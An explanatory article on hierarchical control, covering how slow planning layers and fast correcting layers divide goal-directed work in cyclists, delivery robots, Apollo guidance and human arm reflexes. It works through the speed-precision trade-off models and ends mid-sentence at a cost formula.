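# Hierarchical Control of Goal-Directed Behaviour: How a Slow Planning Layer and a Fast Correcting Layer Divide the Work

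## What is divided when control is split between a slow layer and a fast one?

Hierarchical control organises an agent so that different parts serve the same goal on different timescales. A slow layer looks far ahead and chooses the destination and the route. A fast layer keeps the agent on that route when something pushes it off. Engineers build aircraft, robots and power grids this way, and many neuroscientists and psychologists describe human movement, and sometimes human thought, the same way. The slow layer is also called strategic, deliberative or cognitive, and the fast layer is also called compensatory, reflexive or sensorimotor.

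### A cyclist on a trail

A cyclist riding a mountain bike down a winding, bumpy trail wants to stay in the middle of it. The rider can see the bends coming but feels the roots and stones only when the wheel hits them. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) turned this situation into a laboratory steering task in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*.

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a quantity where it should be, has terms for the parts of this task. Here the quantity is the bike's sideways position. The *set point* is the value or path that a controller has to hold or follow, in this case the middle of the trail. (A Pearson control textbook uses "setpoint", "reference" and "desired input" interchangeably, and gives the example of a thermostat setting that goes from 55 to 65 degrees Fahrenheit at six in the morning.) The *tracking error*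 is the gap between the set point and the bike's actual position. A *disturbance* is anything other than the rider's own action that pushes the bike away from where it should be, such as a stone. A bend also counts as a disturbance, because the trail turns while the bike carries straight on, which opens the same kind of gap. Nakahira and colleagues put bumps and bends into a single term of their model for this reason.

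The rider senses the gap, steers to close it and senses again. This cycle is a *control loop*. *Feedback* is correcting a deviation after sensing it. *Feedforward* is acting on a disturbance before it takes effect, as when the rider starts to lean before the bend begins. Feedback works whatever caused the error, but it is always late because the error has to occur first. Feedforward can in principle prevent the error altogether, but it works only against disturbances the rider can anticipate, and only as well as the rider can predict what a lean or a turn of the handlebars will do. Such an internal prediction is called a *forward model*.

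How late a correction comes depends on the controller's *delay*, the time it needs to respond, and on the *advance warning*, the time between seeing a disturbance coming and feeling its effect. The *net delay* is the delay minus the warning. A rider who travels at five metres a second and sees a bend fifteen metres off has three seconds of warning. If the rider needs half a second to respond, the net delay is minus two and a half seconds, which is time to spare. At twice the speed, the warning shrinks to a second and a half. A stone gives no warning, so the net delay is the whole response time. At five metres a second, the same rider would travel two and a half metres before responding to it. A reflex that took a twentieth of a second would cut that to twenty-five centimetres. Pathways also differ in *signalling rate*, the number of bits they carry per time step. A pathway with a low rate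 has few grades between a hard push and a gentle one, so its corrections are coarse.

The last term, the *planning horizon*, is how far into the future a controller looks when it picks an action. The cyclist's slow layer uses the view of the trail, looks some seconds ahead (minutes, if there is a fork to choose at), and revises its choice now and then. It can change the line itself by swinging wide, braking or taking the other path. The fast layer uses muscle stretch and motion sensed by the inner ear. Its horizon barely extends past the present, it updates all the time, and it can change only the small forces that hold the bike to the line. Nakahira and colleagues place the planning in the cerebral cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and the fast corrections in the spinal cord. But vision serves both layers. Heinrich (2026), in *Hierarchies of Action Control*,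 found that near looks support immediate control and far looks support planning.

A fast layer can use feedforward and a slow one feedback, as the rider's eyes show. When the head jolts, a reflex driven by the inner ear turns the eyes the other way. Nakahira and colleagues describe its circuits as fast feedforward, while the slower loop, which follows a moving target by sight, uses feedback. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the delays at roughly 10 milliseconds for the reflex and 100 for vision, and suggested a test anyone can do. If you keep your head still and wave a hand from side to side, faster and faster, the hand starts to blur at one or two swings a second. If you keep the hand still and shake your head instead, the blur starts at a much higher frequency.

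### The layer below as a body

The standard textbook description of how such layers fit together comes from artificial intelligence. In *Hierarchical Control*, Poole and Mackworth begin by rejecting the design a newcomer might draw, in which sensors send a full description of the world to a reasoning engine, which then sends commands to the motors. They argue that this design is too slow, and that slow reasoning about distant goals is hard to reconcile with the quick reactions needed to avoid obstacles.

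Their alternative is a stack of controllers in which each layer treats everything beneath it as a *virtual body*. A layer sends commands to that body and receives percepts from it, meaning reports of what the layers below have sensed, much as it would if the body were hardware. Each layer also has a memory, its *belief state*. At every step it works from three inputs (memory, percepts from below, commands from above) and computes three outputs, with a function for each:

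- remember: S × P_low × C_high → S
- command: S × P_low × C_high → C_low
- tell: S × P_low × C_high → P_high

S is the set of belief states. A layer receives percepts P_low from below and sends percepts P_high up. It receives commands C_high from above and sends commands C_low down. It exchanges nothing else with its neighbours.

Poole and Mackworth's example is a delivery robot that drives at constant speed, cannot stop, has no map, and has one whisker that detects contact with an obstacle. The top layer holds a list of named places. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the coordinates and turns left whenever the whisker touches something. The bottom layer sets the steering and reports position, direction and the state of the whisker. The top layer receives only one percept, which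 is whether the robot has arrived.

The top layer never deals with obstacles, which keeps it simple. The drawback is that if the time runs out, it removes the place from its list and sends the next coordinates, whether or not the robot got there.

### Guidance, navigation and control

The Apollo spacecraft had the same division, and its engineers documented it in detail. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) opens with this example and defines the parts as most engineers now would. *Guidance* works out a path from the craft's present position to its goal. *Navigation* estimates where the craft is and how it is moving. *Control* works the engines and steering so that the craft follows the path and stays stable. In this account, guidance passes a reference path down to control, and control passes the tracking error back up. Navigation serves both layers and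 belongs to neither, because a route to the goal is useless without the craft's present position and velocity, a point that Grumman's *Apollo News Reference* also makes about the lunar module.

"Navigation" and "guidance" had narrower meanings at first. In his part of *Space Navigation Guidance and Control* (Draper, Wrigley and colleagues, 1965), David Hoag of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined navigation as the measurement and control of a craft's position and velocity while it coasts, and guidance as the same thing while its engine fires. He used separate terms for managing the craft's orientation. Hoag admitted that navigation should cover every phase of flight, and Apollo's engineers were using the word that way by the time of the landings.

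The coast to the moon shows most clearly how seldom a slow layer can act. Hoag's *Apollo Guidance and Navigation*, written before the flights, describes a plan for about forty sightings of stars against the earth or moon on each leg, from fifteen minutes to several hours apart, and about three course corrections. The crew would fire the engine only when the error was large enough, and known well enough, to be worth the fuel.

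The descent to the surface ran much faster but divided control in the same way. According to *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (Klumpp, 1971), the computer ran navigation and most of guidance once every two seconds and the autopilot ten times a second. Guidance compared the current position and velocity with targets that ground staff had loaded before launch, then commanded the direction and strength of the engine's thrust. A connecting routine converted the direction into small changes of attitude. The autopilot made those changes with jets and a swivelling engine mount, but it could not pick a landing site.

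Even so, the throttle routine sometimes overrode the thrust that guidance commanded. The descent engine eroded badly if it ran between about 65 and 93 per cent of its rated thrust, so when guidance commanded a thrust in that range, the routine ran the engine at its maximum.

### Four distinctions that travel together

"Higher" and "lower" can mean at least four things in this literature. One layer may be *slower* than another, updating less often and looking further ahead. It may be more *abstract*, using terms like "the storage room" while the other uses coordinates or wheel angles. It may be *conscious* while the other is automatic. Or it may *command* the other by choosing its set point. When a rider thinks "left of that tree" and lets practised reflexes do the rest, the same layer is higher in all four senses, which makes them easy to confuse.

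Poole and Mackworth define their layers by speed and abstraction, but they bring in consciousness when they offer evidence for such layers in people. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 (fast, automatic, emotional, closed to introspection) and System 2 (slow, deliberate, open to introspection). Their own robot works without consciousness. Its top layer, the slowest and most abstract of the three, is a few lines of code that read places off a list.

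The lunar descent shows that the distinction between slow and fast layers is separate from the one between conscious and automatic control. Guidance ran at a twentieth of the autopilot's rate and set the autopilot's goals, and in the primary mode both were automatic. The conscious parties on board were the two astronauts, who could intervene above guidance (the commander could pick another landing site) or steer by hand. Since no part of a 1969 computer was conscious, the example shows that a slow layer can do its job without awareness. Whether the slow layer in people is the conscious one must be determined by experiment rather than by definition.

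Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, make a broader version of this complaint about psychology. A popular scheme sorts mental processes into two types, one that is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and another with the opposite properties. They argue that the scheme lacks empirical support and that nobody has tested the assumption that processes fall into these two groups. Their objection is to bundling these properties together, so it doesn't count against describing a controller as having two update rates.

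A slow layer and a fast one can also work in parallel, without either controlling the other. In the model that Matni and colleagues adapt from the cycling study, the planning loop and the reflex loop each send their own signal to the muscles, and the two signals add. In the earlier description of the cyclist, by contrast, the slow layer controlled the fast one by choosing the line that the fast layer held the bike to.

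### Layers and levels

A *layer* is a division of function, while a *level* is, roughly, the physical material that carries the function out. Matni and colleagues define levels as the substrates or components of a system, such as molecules, cells and circuits in an animal, or transistors and circuit boards in a machine. The earlier version of the cycling paper by Nakahira and colleagues words this slightly differently, as "levels of abstraction or composition", and gives the brain, the nerve and the molecule as examples. Under either wording, planning and reflex are layers.

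Layers and levels are different ways of dividing a system. The same component can serve two layers. For example, the muscles of the rider's arms carry out both the planned turn and the correction for the stone, and Apollo's guidance and autopilot shared a computer. A single reflex can also be described at several levels, as a control loop, a bundle of nerve fibres or a set of chemical reactions. Anatomy alone is therefore not enough to determine the number of layers, because functions that share a brain region may still be separate layers, and regions that are active separately may do parts of one job. Many writers, including Poole and Mackworth, use "level" to mean a layer.

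## Why should two layers do better than one?

The main argument for splitting control starts from a limit on hardware. With fixed resources, a pathway can be made faster only by making it less precise. A slow, precise pathway suits a bend in the trail, which gives plenty of warning. A stone gives no warning, so every moment of delay adds to the error and speed matters more than precision. A single compromise would be too slow for stones and too coarse for bends, so two pathways that each suit one kind of disturbance should do better. Nakahira and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model small enough to work through by hand.

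### Quick or precise

Their case for the hardware limit comes from nerves. A nerve is a bundle of axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, and the body has only so much space and energy to spend on each bundle. Thick axons conduct faster, but fewer of them fit. The derivation in *Supplementary Information for Diversity enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* treats an axon's conduction speed and its top firing rate as proportional to its radius. If the radius doubles, the signal arrives in half the time and each axon can fire twice as often. But only a quarter as many axons fit, so the nerve as a whole carries half as many bits. Hence

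R = λT_s

where T_s is the time a signal spends in the nerve, R is the signalling rate, and λ grows with the nerve's cross-section. The equation looks odd at first, because a high signalling rate sounds like a fast nerve. It means that, for a given amount of nerve, carrying more bits per step makes all of them arrive later.

The derivation assumes that all the axons in a nerve are the same size, and that neurons encode information in whether a spike occurs in a given short interval. If neurons use the average firing rate instead, the nerve carries about half as much information, but R still rises in proportion to T_s. The wider argument depends only on some trade-off between speed and precision, not on this exact equation.

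Human movement is quick enough for such delays to matter. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* cites a delay of about 160 milliseconds between seeing something and correcting an arm movement, and a duration of under 200 milliseconds for a top table-tennis player's forehand topspin swing. A player who saw an error at the start of the swing would have less than 40 milliseconds left to correct it.

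### The smallest error a controller can guarantee

The model follows the cyclist's sideways error from one time step to the next:

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t)

Here x is the tracking error, w is the disturbance and u is the controller's correction. The largest disturbance counts as one unit. A controller with no delay and unlimited precision would set u(t) to −x(t) − w(t), and the error would always be zero. Any error therefore comes from delay or coarse corrections.

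The first source of error is delay. The net delay is T = T_s + T_i − T_a, where T_s is the time for conduction along the nerve, T_i is the time for everything else (sensing, computing, moving the muscles), and T_a is the advance warning. If T is three steps, the controller has not yet corrected for the three latest pushes. In the worst case, they all went the same way and the bike is three units off. If T is zero or negative, delay adds no error. The worst-case delay error is therefore max(0, T).

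A pathway with R bits can choose among only 2^R corrections, and this coarseness leaves some error after each one. Suppose this leftover error never exceeds X. A new push can raise it to X + 1 before the next correction. At best, the controller can space its possible corrections evenly over that range, which leaves an error of at most (X + 1)/2^R. For the error to stay within the same limit, this remainder must equal X. Solving X = (X + 1)/2^R gives X = 1/(2^R − 1).

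The two parts add up to a worst-case error of

max(0, T) + 1/(2^R − 1)

No controller can guarantee a smaller error than this, and a suitable one achieves it. The error is measured in multiples of the largest push, so if a bump can shift the bike by at most one centimetre per step, the error is in centimetres. Delay error grows in proportion to the delay, while coarseness error shrinks very fast as bits are added, from 1 unit with one bit to 1/3 with two and 1/255 with eight.

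The worst-case error matters most on a trail with a drop beside it. For a ride across an open field, where a large error does little harm, Nakahira and colleagues use the mean squared error instead. Its formula has the same form, with 2R in place of R.

Combining the formula with R = λT_s shows what kind of nerve suits each situation. When the disturbance gives no warning, each extra step of delay in the nerve adds a full unit of error, and beyond the first few bits the added precision removes less error than that. The best nerve therefore has a few thick axons. Its ideal delay doesn't depend on T_i, so the same nerve would suit tasks with quite different internal delays. When there is ample warning, delay adds no error until the warning runs out, so the best nerve has many thin axons and takes as long as the warning allows.

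In this model an uncorrected error stays the same size, but some errors grow, such as the lean of a bicycle that is tipping over. Matni and colleagues extend the formula to such cases by multiplying the old error by a factor a at each step. With a = 2, a net delay of three steps and R = 2 bits, the worst-case error is 11 units, compared with 3.33 when a = 1. If a is 2^R or larger, no controller can keep the error bounded. Delay adds much more to the worst-case error when uncorrected errors grow, which strengthens the case for a quick pathway.

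### Different pathways against identical ones

The two-layer version of the model gives each kind of disturbance its own loop. A reflex loop with delay T_l and rate R_l deals with bumps, and a planning loop with delay T_h and rate R_h deals with bends. Their corrections add. Bends have a maximum size of 1 and bumps a maximum size of ε. If the warning of a bend is longer than T_h, the smallest worst-case error is

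{T_l + T_i + 1/(2^R_l − 1)}ε + 1/(2^R_h − 1)

The part with ε is the error from bumps, and the last term is the error from bends, to which delay contributes nothing.

The effect is easy to see in whole time steps. Let λ = 1 for both pathways, so that each carries as many bits per step as its delay in steps. Assume also that T_i = 2, ε = 1, and the warning is ample.

| Reflex path (delay and bits) | Planning path (delay and bits) | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
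|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.33 | 0.33 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.14 | 0.14 | 5.29 |
| 8 | 8 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.01 |

The best pair of identical pathways has a delay of two steps and gives an error of about 4.67. The pair with one quick and one precise pathway gives about 4.00, 14 per cent less. Nakahira and colleagues call such a combination a *diversity-enabled sweet spot*, in which each layer is either slow or imprecise but the layers together keep both kinds of error low.

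A designer who can choose any pair of pathways can always choose identical ones, so the freedom to make them different can never hurt. It is therefore unsurprising that the different pair does better. The size of the gain is more informative, and here it is modest. Three of the remaining four units come purely from the delay in responding to bumps, which planning cannot remove.

The table also doesn't show whether two pathways beat one, but the same arithmetic can settle that for this example. Suppose a single nerve with the combined cross-section (λ = 2) carries both corrections, and its controller receives information about both the trail and the bumps. With a delay of one step, the nerve carries two bits. Bumps still go uncorrected for three steps, and the coarseness now applies to two unit-sized disturbances at once, so the error is 3 + 2/3, or about 3.67, which is lower than the two-path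 design's 4.00.

Two pathways again do better than one if they share the nerve unevenly. The planning path has ample warning, so its delay adds no error. It therefore needs only an eighth of the nerve (λ = 0.25) and can take 32 steps to carry its eight bits. The reflex path gets the rest (λ = 1.75), and the total error falls to about 3.43. In this model, then, a separate slow pathway is useful because it handles the foreseeable work with very little of the nerve and leaves most of it for the work that can't wait. Nakahira and colleagues held the two shares fixed, though they note that their analysis extends to choosing them.

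### Tests with a steering wheel

Nakahira and colleagues ran experiments on this model with four people. Each watched a trail scroll down a screen and turned a gaming wheel to keep a cursor on it. In one condition, the trail was straight and a motor pushed the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps. In another, there were no bumps, but the trail switched between left and right at unpredictable moments, by angles of 10 to 80 degrees. A third condition combined the two.

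If separate loops handle bumps and bends without interfering with each other, the error in the combined condition should equal the sum of the errors in the bumps-only and bends-only conditions. The summed and combined errors had a correlation of 0.57, and a t-test found no significant difference between them. Nakahira and colleagues concluded that the layers could be analysed separately.

This is weaker support than it may sound. A correlation of 0.57 means that the summed errors account for about a third of the variation in the joint error. The correlation also doesn't show whether the two are similar in size, since joint errors half as large as the sums could correlate with them just as well. The t-test does compare sizes, but with four participants a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. An equivalence test would have addressed the claim directly by checking whether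 the difference was smaller than a margin fixed beforehand.

A more fundamental problem is that any linear controller, however many layers it has, responds to two simultaneous disturbances with the sum of its responses to each. Additive errors would show that the two responses don't interfere, which the model requires, but they wouldn't show that two loops produce the responses.

Other experiments suggest that additivity is a fair approximation, with exceptions. *Tool Compensation and User Strategy during Human-Robot Teleoperation* (2024) cites a study in which people's responses to a moving target and to a disturbance roughly added together. In *Human body-sway steady-state responses to small amplitude tilts and translations* (2022), people stood on a platform that could tilt and slide at the same time. Adding the second motion often made little difference to the response to the first. But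 the response to the smallest tilt, half a degree, changed when the platform also slid 1.5 centimetres. This may be because people stiffen their ankles differently when both motions occur, which would alter the system that the two corrections act on.

Timing gives better evidence of two processes. In the steering task, wheel movements lagged bumps by about 367 milliseconds and changes in the trail by about 1,000 milliseconds, and both lags stayed roughly the same when the two disturbances came together. The model predicts this order. However, 367 milliseconds is several times as long as a stretch reflex takes. This lag is the delay at which the push and the response match best, so the response can begin well before then. Even so, the bump condition may have measured a quick voluntary response as much as a reflex.

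The two processes can be separated more cleanly when damage affects one more than the other. *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia* reports a virtual reality experiment in which people followed a moving target by hand while a disturbance shifted where the hand appeared. Because the target's motion and the disturbance were unrelated, the researchers could estimate the response to the target separately from the correction of errors. Cerebellar ataxia, a loss of coordination caused by damage to the cerebellum, delayed the two by different amounts. This difference would be hard to explain if both ran through one pathway with a single delay.

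Nakahira and colleagues also tested the error formula by making the steering worse in controlled ways. They added up to 0.4 seconds of delay, or gave up to 0.8 seconds of extra view of the trail, which counts as negative delay. Separately, they limited the wheel's input to between one and seven bits. In a third condition, they set the delay according to the number of bits, using the rule T = (R − 5)/20, so that one bit came with 0.2 seconds of extra view and seven bits came with 0.1 seconds of delay. Each setting lasted 30 seconds, and they discarded the data from the first ten.

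With both handicaps, participants' error was close to the sum of their errors with each one alone, after the experimenters subtracted ordinary steering error, which would otherwise count twice. In a version with gentler bends, mean squared errors gave a consistent result. This evidence is more convincing than the bumps-and-bends comparison because the experimenters set the delay and the precision themselves and could compare the errors with a predicted curve. But it concerns the two sources of error within one loop. And because the experimenters imposed the trade-off between speed and precision, the experiment can't show that the nervous system faces the same one.

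### The nerves behind a steady gaze

Nakahira and colleagues turn to anatomy. The *vestibulo-ocular reflex* steadies the eyes when the head jolts, using signals that the vestibular nerve carries from the inner ear to the brainstem. Because jolts come without warning, a few thick axons work best for this nerve in the model. The optic nerve supplies the slower visual loop, where many thin axons work best because objects usually move predictably.

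The axon counts are consistent with this. The vestibular nerve has about 20,000 axons with a mean diameter near 3 micrometres, and the optic nerve has about a million with a mean diameter near 0.6 micrometres. Nakahira and colleagues describe the nerves they compare as similar in cross-section. With the slightly more exact diameters from Matni and colleagues, 2.88 and 0.64 micrometres, equal cross-sections would allow the optic nerve about twenty times as many axons as the vestibular nerve. It has about fifty times as many, so its axons are thinner but have a larger total cross-section.

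The comparison is suggestive, but other explanations fit it too. Nakahira and colleagues point out that the reflex needs only the head's velocity in three dimensions, whereas vision has to convey an image. That difference alone could account for the optic nerve's million axons. Thin axons also don't explain most of vision's longer delay, which Nakahira and colleagues attribute to the signal's route through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and several areas of cortex before it returns to the structures that move the eyes. Two nerves are also a small sample from which to infer a design principle.

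The eye reflex also shows how a slow process can improve a fast one without taking over its work. Because the reflex is feedforward, it gets no immediate feedback on whether it has turned the eyes by the right amount. If it turns them too far or not far enough, the image slips across the retina. The cerebellum uses that slip to adjust the reflex's *gain*, the ratio of eye movement to head movement. This keeps the reflex accurate as a child's head grows or when someone puts on new glasses. The gain also changes when the eyes converge on something close, even before they have finished moving. The two-layer formula leaves out these changes in gain because it treats the loops as independent.

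### When the advantage disappears

The error splits into two terms only if bumps and bends are unrelated and each is small enough for its own loop to handle. A large bump can require more force than the muscles can produce, leaving none for the bend. It can also shake the head and blur the view that the planning loop relies on. Nakahira and colleagues accept that errors may not add in such conditions. Their participants sat in a steady chair and the bumps moved only the wheel, which favoured the result the researchers were looking for.

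Too little warning also removes the advantage. If T_h exceeds the warning T_a, the difference adds to the total error. In the worked example, a planning path with a delay of eight steps and only five steps of warning would add three units of error. A designer could shorten the path to five steps and five bits, for a total error of about 4.03. With two steps of warning, the best different pair gives 4.33 and the best identical pair gives 4.67. With one step, both give 5.00, so there is no reason to make the pathways different. A cyclist who speeds up or rides into fog has less warning, and so gains less from having different pathways.

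In the model, extra warning never hurts, but people may be able to have too much of it. *The Impact of Reference-Command Preview on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior* (2023) compared groups of eleven people as they learned to make a system follow an unpredictable command. Three groups could see some of the command in advance. Over the trials, their feedforward responses came 33 to 46 per cent closer to the ideal, which is the input that would make the system follow the command exactly. A group with no preview did not improve in this way. Preview helped people compensate for the delay in their senses, but the paper also suggests that too much of it may lower performance by upsetting the timing of the feedforward response. The useful amount of warning therefore depends on how well the planner can use it.

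Different pathways are also pointless when the tasks are alike. Matni and colleagues illustrate this with travel. Walking is enough for a trip of one block. A long journey goes best with a mix of plane, bus and walking, because a plane is fast but stops only at airports, while a walker is slow but can reach any door.

Matni and colleagues also define a sweet spot in general terms. When a design has several goals, it is *Pareto optimal* if improving it on one goal would make it worse on another. Among these designs, they pick the one whose worst result is least bad. They then measure how far it falls short of the other Pareto optimal designs on each goal, and call the largest shortfall σ. If σ is near zero, the design does almost as well on every goal as any other Pareto optimal design.

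The worked case represents two layers, each with its own task, as two sets of linear equations, A_1x = b_1 and A_2x = b_2. A single x has to come as close as possible to satisfying both sets. If no row of A_1 also appears in A_2, some x satisfies both exactly, and σ, which measures the remaining error, is zero. A shared row requires the same quantity to equal two numbers, one from b_1 and one from b_2. If the numbers agree, the shared row adds no error. If they differ, the best compromise is halfway between them, which misses each by half the gap, so σ is a quarter of the squared gaps added up over the shared rows. The mathematics makes the idea of matching layers to tasks precise, but it doesn't include time, delay or disturbance, so it can't show that real controllers behave this way.

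However, each extra layer needs nerve, muscle or computing power that something else could use. Feedback that reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies also increases it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. Nakahira and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off in evolution, where a system that becomes better at one task with fixed resources may become more fragile at another.

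### The cost of replanning

The argument so far supports two parallel pathways, neither of which sets a goal for the other. A separate argument, based on the amount of computation required, supports a hierarchy in which the slow layer sets goals for the fast one.

A planner that searches through possible futures takes time, and the world changes while it searches. Matni and colleagues begin with the whole problem of finding a rule for the motors that satisfies a list of goals, respects the physics of the machine and keeps it out of forbidden states. They break this into three easier problems because nobody can solve it directly for a complex robot in the time available. A decision layer divides the space into cells and picks a sequence of them. A planning layer uses a simplified description of the robot to draw a path through those cells. A feedback layer works the motors to follow the path.

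The running example is a small wheeled robot that has to visit the centre of a square arena and then its top right corner. The decision layer works on a grid of 14 by 14 cells and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The planning layer turns the chosen cells into a smooth path a limited number of steps ahead. Neither layer uses the robot's heading. Only the feedback layer accounts for the fact that a wheeled robot can't slide sideways.

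Each layer can then run at its own pace. Decisions take the most computation, so the top layer makes them least often, while the layers below handle unexpected disturbances. The planning layer typically uses *model predictive control*, which computes a plan for a fixed number of steps, carries out the first step, and plans again from wherever the robot has ended up. A robot's feedback layer often runs more than a thousand times a second, which allows it to be very simple. A common version pushes each joint back in proportion to its error in position and velocity, without a model of the robot's dynamics. Matni and colleagues stress that such a controller works even on a walking robot, whose dynamics are complex, because it runs so fast and responds only to the tracking error.

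The division has a drawback. A planner that uses a simplified model can plan a path that the machine is unable to follow, so it has to leave a margin for tracking error. In the example, the arena extends from −1 to 1, and the planner allows for the robot straying by up to 0.05 in either direction by keeping its path that much further from the walls. The margin is sufficient only if the robot stays within that limit. Matni and colleagues admit that choosing where to divide the problem is still partly an art, and that they have no quantitative method for choosing the number of layers. Their derivation also leaves out disturbances and model errors, which a fast layer is meant to correct.

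This argument depends on how long planning takes, so it would apply even to a robot whose wires were all instant and exact. But if the robot's planner could work out a complete new plan every thousandth of a second, using a full description of the machine, it would not need a simpler controller to act between plans. A nervous system would gain less from such a planner, because its commands would still have to travel along nerves that can be fast or precise but not both.

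## What can fast human corrections do, and what do they know of the goal?

Some human corrections that begin within a tenth of a second of a disturbance already depend on what the person is trying to do. This distinguishes them from the wheeled robot's feedback layer, which responds only to tracking error, and from the common idea of a reflex, in which the arm simply pushes back when pushed.

### From a push to a correction

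In a typical experiment, a person holds the handle of a robot, which pushes the arm without warning. Electrodes on the skin record the activity of the muscle that the push stretches. Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, divides this activity into three phases.

| Response | Starts after about | Main pathway | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
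| Short-latency | 20 ms | Spinal cord | Mostly the size of the stretch |
| Long-latency | 60 ms | Several, including a loop through the motor cortex | Also the instruction, the target, obstacles and the mechanics of the arm |
| Voluntary | 100 ms | Cortex and the regions connected to it | Whatever the person can perceive and decide in the time |

The short-latency response comes too early for a signal to have reached the brain and returned. The long-latency response is harder to classify, because it comes before people can react voluntarily but has much of the flexibility of voluntary movement.

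Some of the evidence that the long-latency response involves the primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to the spinal cord, comes from people with Klippel-Feil syndrome. In the patients Pruszynski discusses, the fibres from the motor cortex branch to both sides of the body, so an intended movement of one hand also moves the other. When experimenters stretched the finger muscles of one hand, the short-latency response occurred only in that hand, but the long-latency response occurred in both. The long-latency signal must therefore have passed through the motor cortex, or a region above it, before it branched. In monkeys, motor cortex neurons that connect directly to the neurons controlling the muscles also fire early enough to contribute. But muscles can respond in the long-latency period even without the motor cortex, and Pruszynski expects that the cerebellum and the brainstem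 also contribute.

### Responses that depend on the goal

Evarts and Tanji trained monkeys to respond to the same push by either pulling or pushing a handle, depending on an instruction. According to Pruszynski, neurons in the motor cortex began to respond about 20 milliseconds after the push, and this early response was much the same for both instructions. The neurons' activity depended on the instruction from about 40 milliseconds, and the muscles' activity did from about 70 milliseconds. Pruszynski and colleagues later found similar timing when they used target positions instead of instructions.

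Another possible explanation for the effect of an instruction such as "push back" is that the person prepares the whole movement beforehand and the push triggers it, without any change in the reflex itself. Lee and Perreault (2019), in *Stabilizing stretch reflexes are modulated independently*, studied both processes in people reaching with a robot that changed how stable their surroundings were, and found that the two vary independently. Long-latency activity can therefore be a mixture of adjusted reflexes and early release of a prepared movement. Consistent with this, Pruszynski cites evidence that disrupting the motor cortex with magnetic stimulation left the effect of an instruction intact but changed the effect of the environment's stability.

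Experiments that vary the shape of a target give better evidence that the goal adjusts the correction, because the right response depends on where an unpredictable push has moved the hand. Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012), in *Influence of the behavioral goal and environmental obstacles on rapid feedback responses*, found that people correct a sideways push less when reaching for a wide target than for a narrow one. The muscle activity already differs in the long-latency period. Obstacles also increase or decrease the response in this period so that the hand avoids them.

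The response can even depend on what comes after the current target. In *Task-dependent coarticulation of movement sequences* (2024), fifteen people reached for two targets in succession. When a robot pushed the hand to the right, the long-latency response of a chest muscle was larger in sequences that led to the right than in those that led to the left.

Fast corrections also account for the body's mechanics. A twist at the elbow also moves the shoulder, so the stretch of a shoulder muscle isn't enough to tell which joint was twisted. Pruszynski and colleagues applied twists to monkeys' elbows or shoulders that produced the same shoulder movement. Neurons in the motor cortex at first responded identically to both. After 40 to 50 milliseconds their responses differed, and about 20 milliseconds later the shoulder muscles responded appropriately. A reflex that connected each muscle only to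 its own stretch sensors could not do this.

Recent work suggests that the goal can adjust even the short-latency response if there is time to prepare. *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* (2021) linked the direction of a planned reach to changes in the sensitivity of muscle spindles, the sensors that detect stretch. In *Assistive Loading Promotes Goal-Directed Tuning of Stretch Reflex Gains* (2023), participants saw which target they would have to reach for, and a robot then moved their hand by 3.5 centimetres. A muscle's short-latency response was weaker when reaching the target would stretch that muscle, which is useful because a strong reflex would resist the reach.

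The effect was clearest when the muscle carried no load. Pruszynski and colleagues had loaded the muscle beforehand so that they could detect any change in its activity, which may be one reason why the tuning was hard to see in earlier experiments. The tuning also depends on how long people have to prepare. Earlier studies had found it only when people had more than 250 milliseconds between seeing the target and the signal to move. Rohlén, Torell and Dimitriou (2025), in *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses*, compared six delays from 250 to 500 milliseconds and found that preparation time affected the tuning. A response that takes 20 milliseconds can therefore reflect the goal, but only because the nervous system began adjusting it at least 200 milliseconds earlier.

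### Corrections guided by sight

Visual corrections take longer. To study them, experimenters hide a person's hand, show a cursor in its place and make the cursor jump sideways during a reach. The muscles first respond about 90 milliseconds after the jump. In experiments with 49 people, this first response grew with the size of the jump only up to about two centimetres. It also depended on the target's shape, and was less than half as strong for a bar 14 centimetres wide as for a dot two centimetres across.

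When an obstacle blocked the direct route from the displaced cursor to the target, the first response still drove the hand straight at the target. The muscles began to steer the hand around the obstacle only after 120 milliseconds or more. In one arrangement, each person hit an obstacle about ten times while completing 60 successful trials.

The visual response seems to have two phases, an early one that varies in strength with the target and a later one that can take a different route. The brain might instead have needed the extra time to work out where the cursor was. In that case, people should have reacted sooner when the obstacle was closer to the original path, because a smaller change in the estimated position would have put the cursor past it. But moving the obstacle from five centimetres away to two made no significant difference.

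Reward may also affect only the later phase of a correction. In *Rapid Visuomotor Responses Reflect Value-Based Decisions* (2019), the relative value of two targets began to affect the correction 163 milliseconds after a cursor jump, about 35 milliseconds after the correction itself began. That delay is less certain, because the response is small at first and noise could hide an early effect.

It is unclear where the earliest visual response arises. One candidate is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits* (2024) reports that in monkeys, pushes on the arm and jumps of the cursor or target activate similar circuits in the motor cortex, but the visual correction may still start elsewhere.

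### Leaving harmless errors alone

Todorov and Jordan's 2002 theory of *optimal feedback control* explains why a wide target weakens the correction. *Rapid Feedback Responses Arise From Precomputed Gains* (Franklin, 2016) describes the nervous system as calculating a series of *feedback gains* before a movement, each of which is the size of the correction per unit of error. Together the gains form a *control policy*, a rule that gives a command for every state the arm might be in. The best policy minimises, on average, a combined measure of inaccuracy and effort.

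Česonis and Franklin (2021), in *Mixed-horizon optimal feedback control as a model of human movement*, write the cost of a reach as

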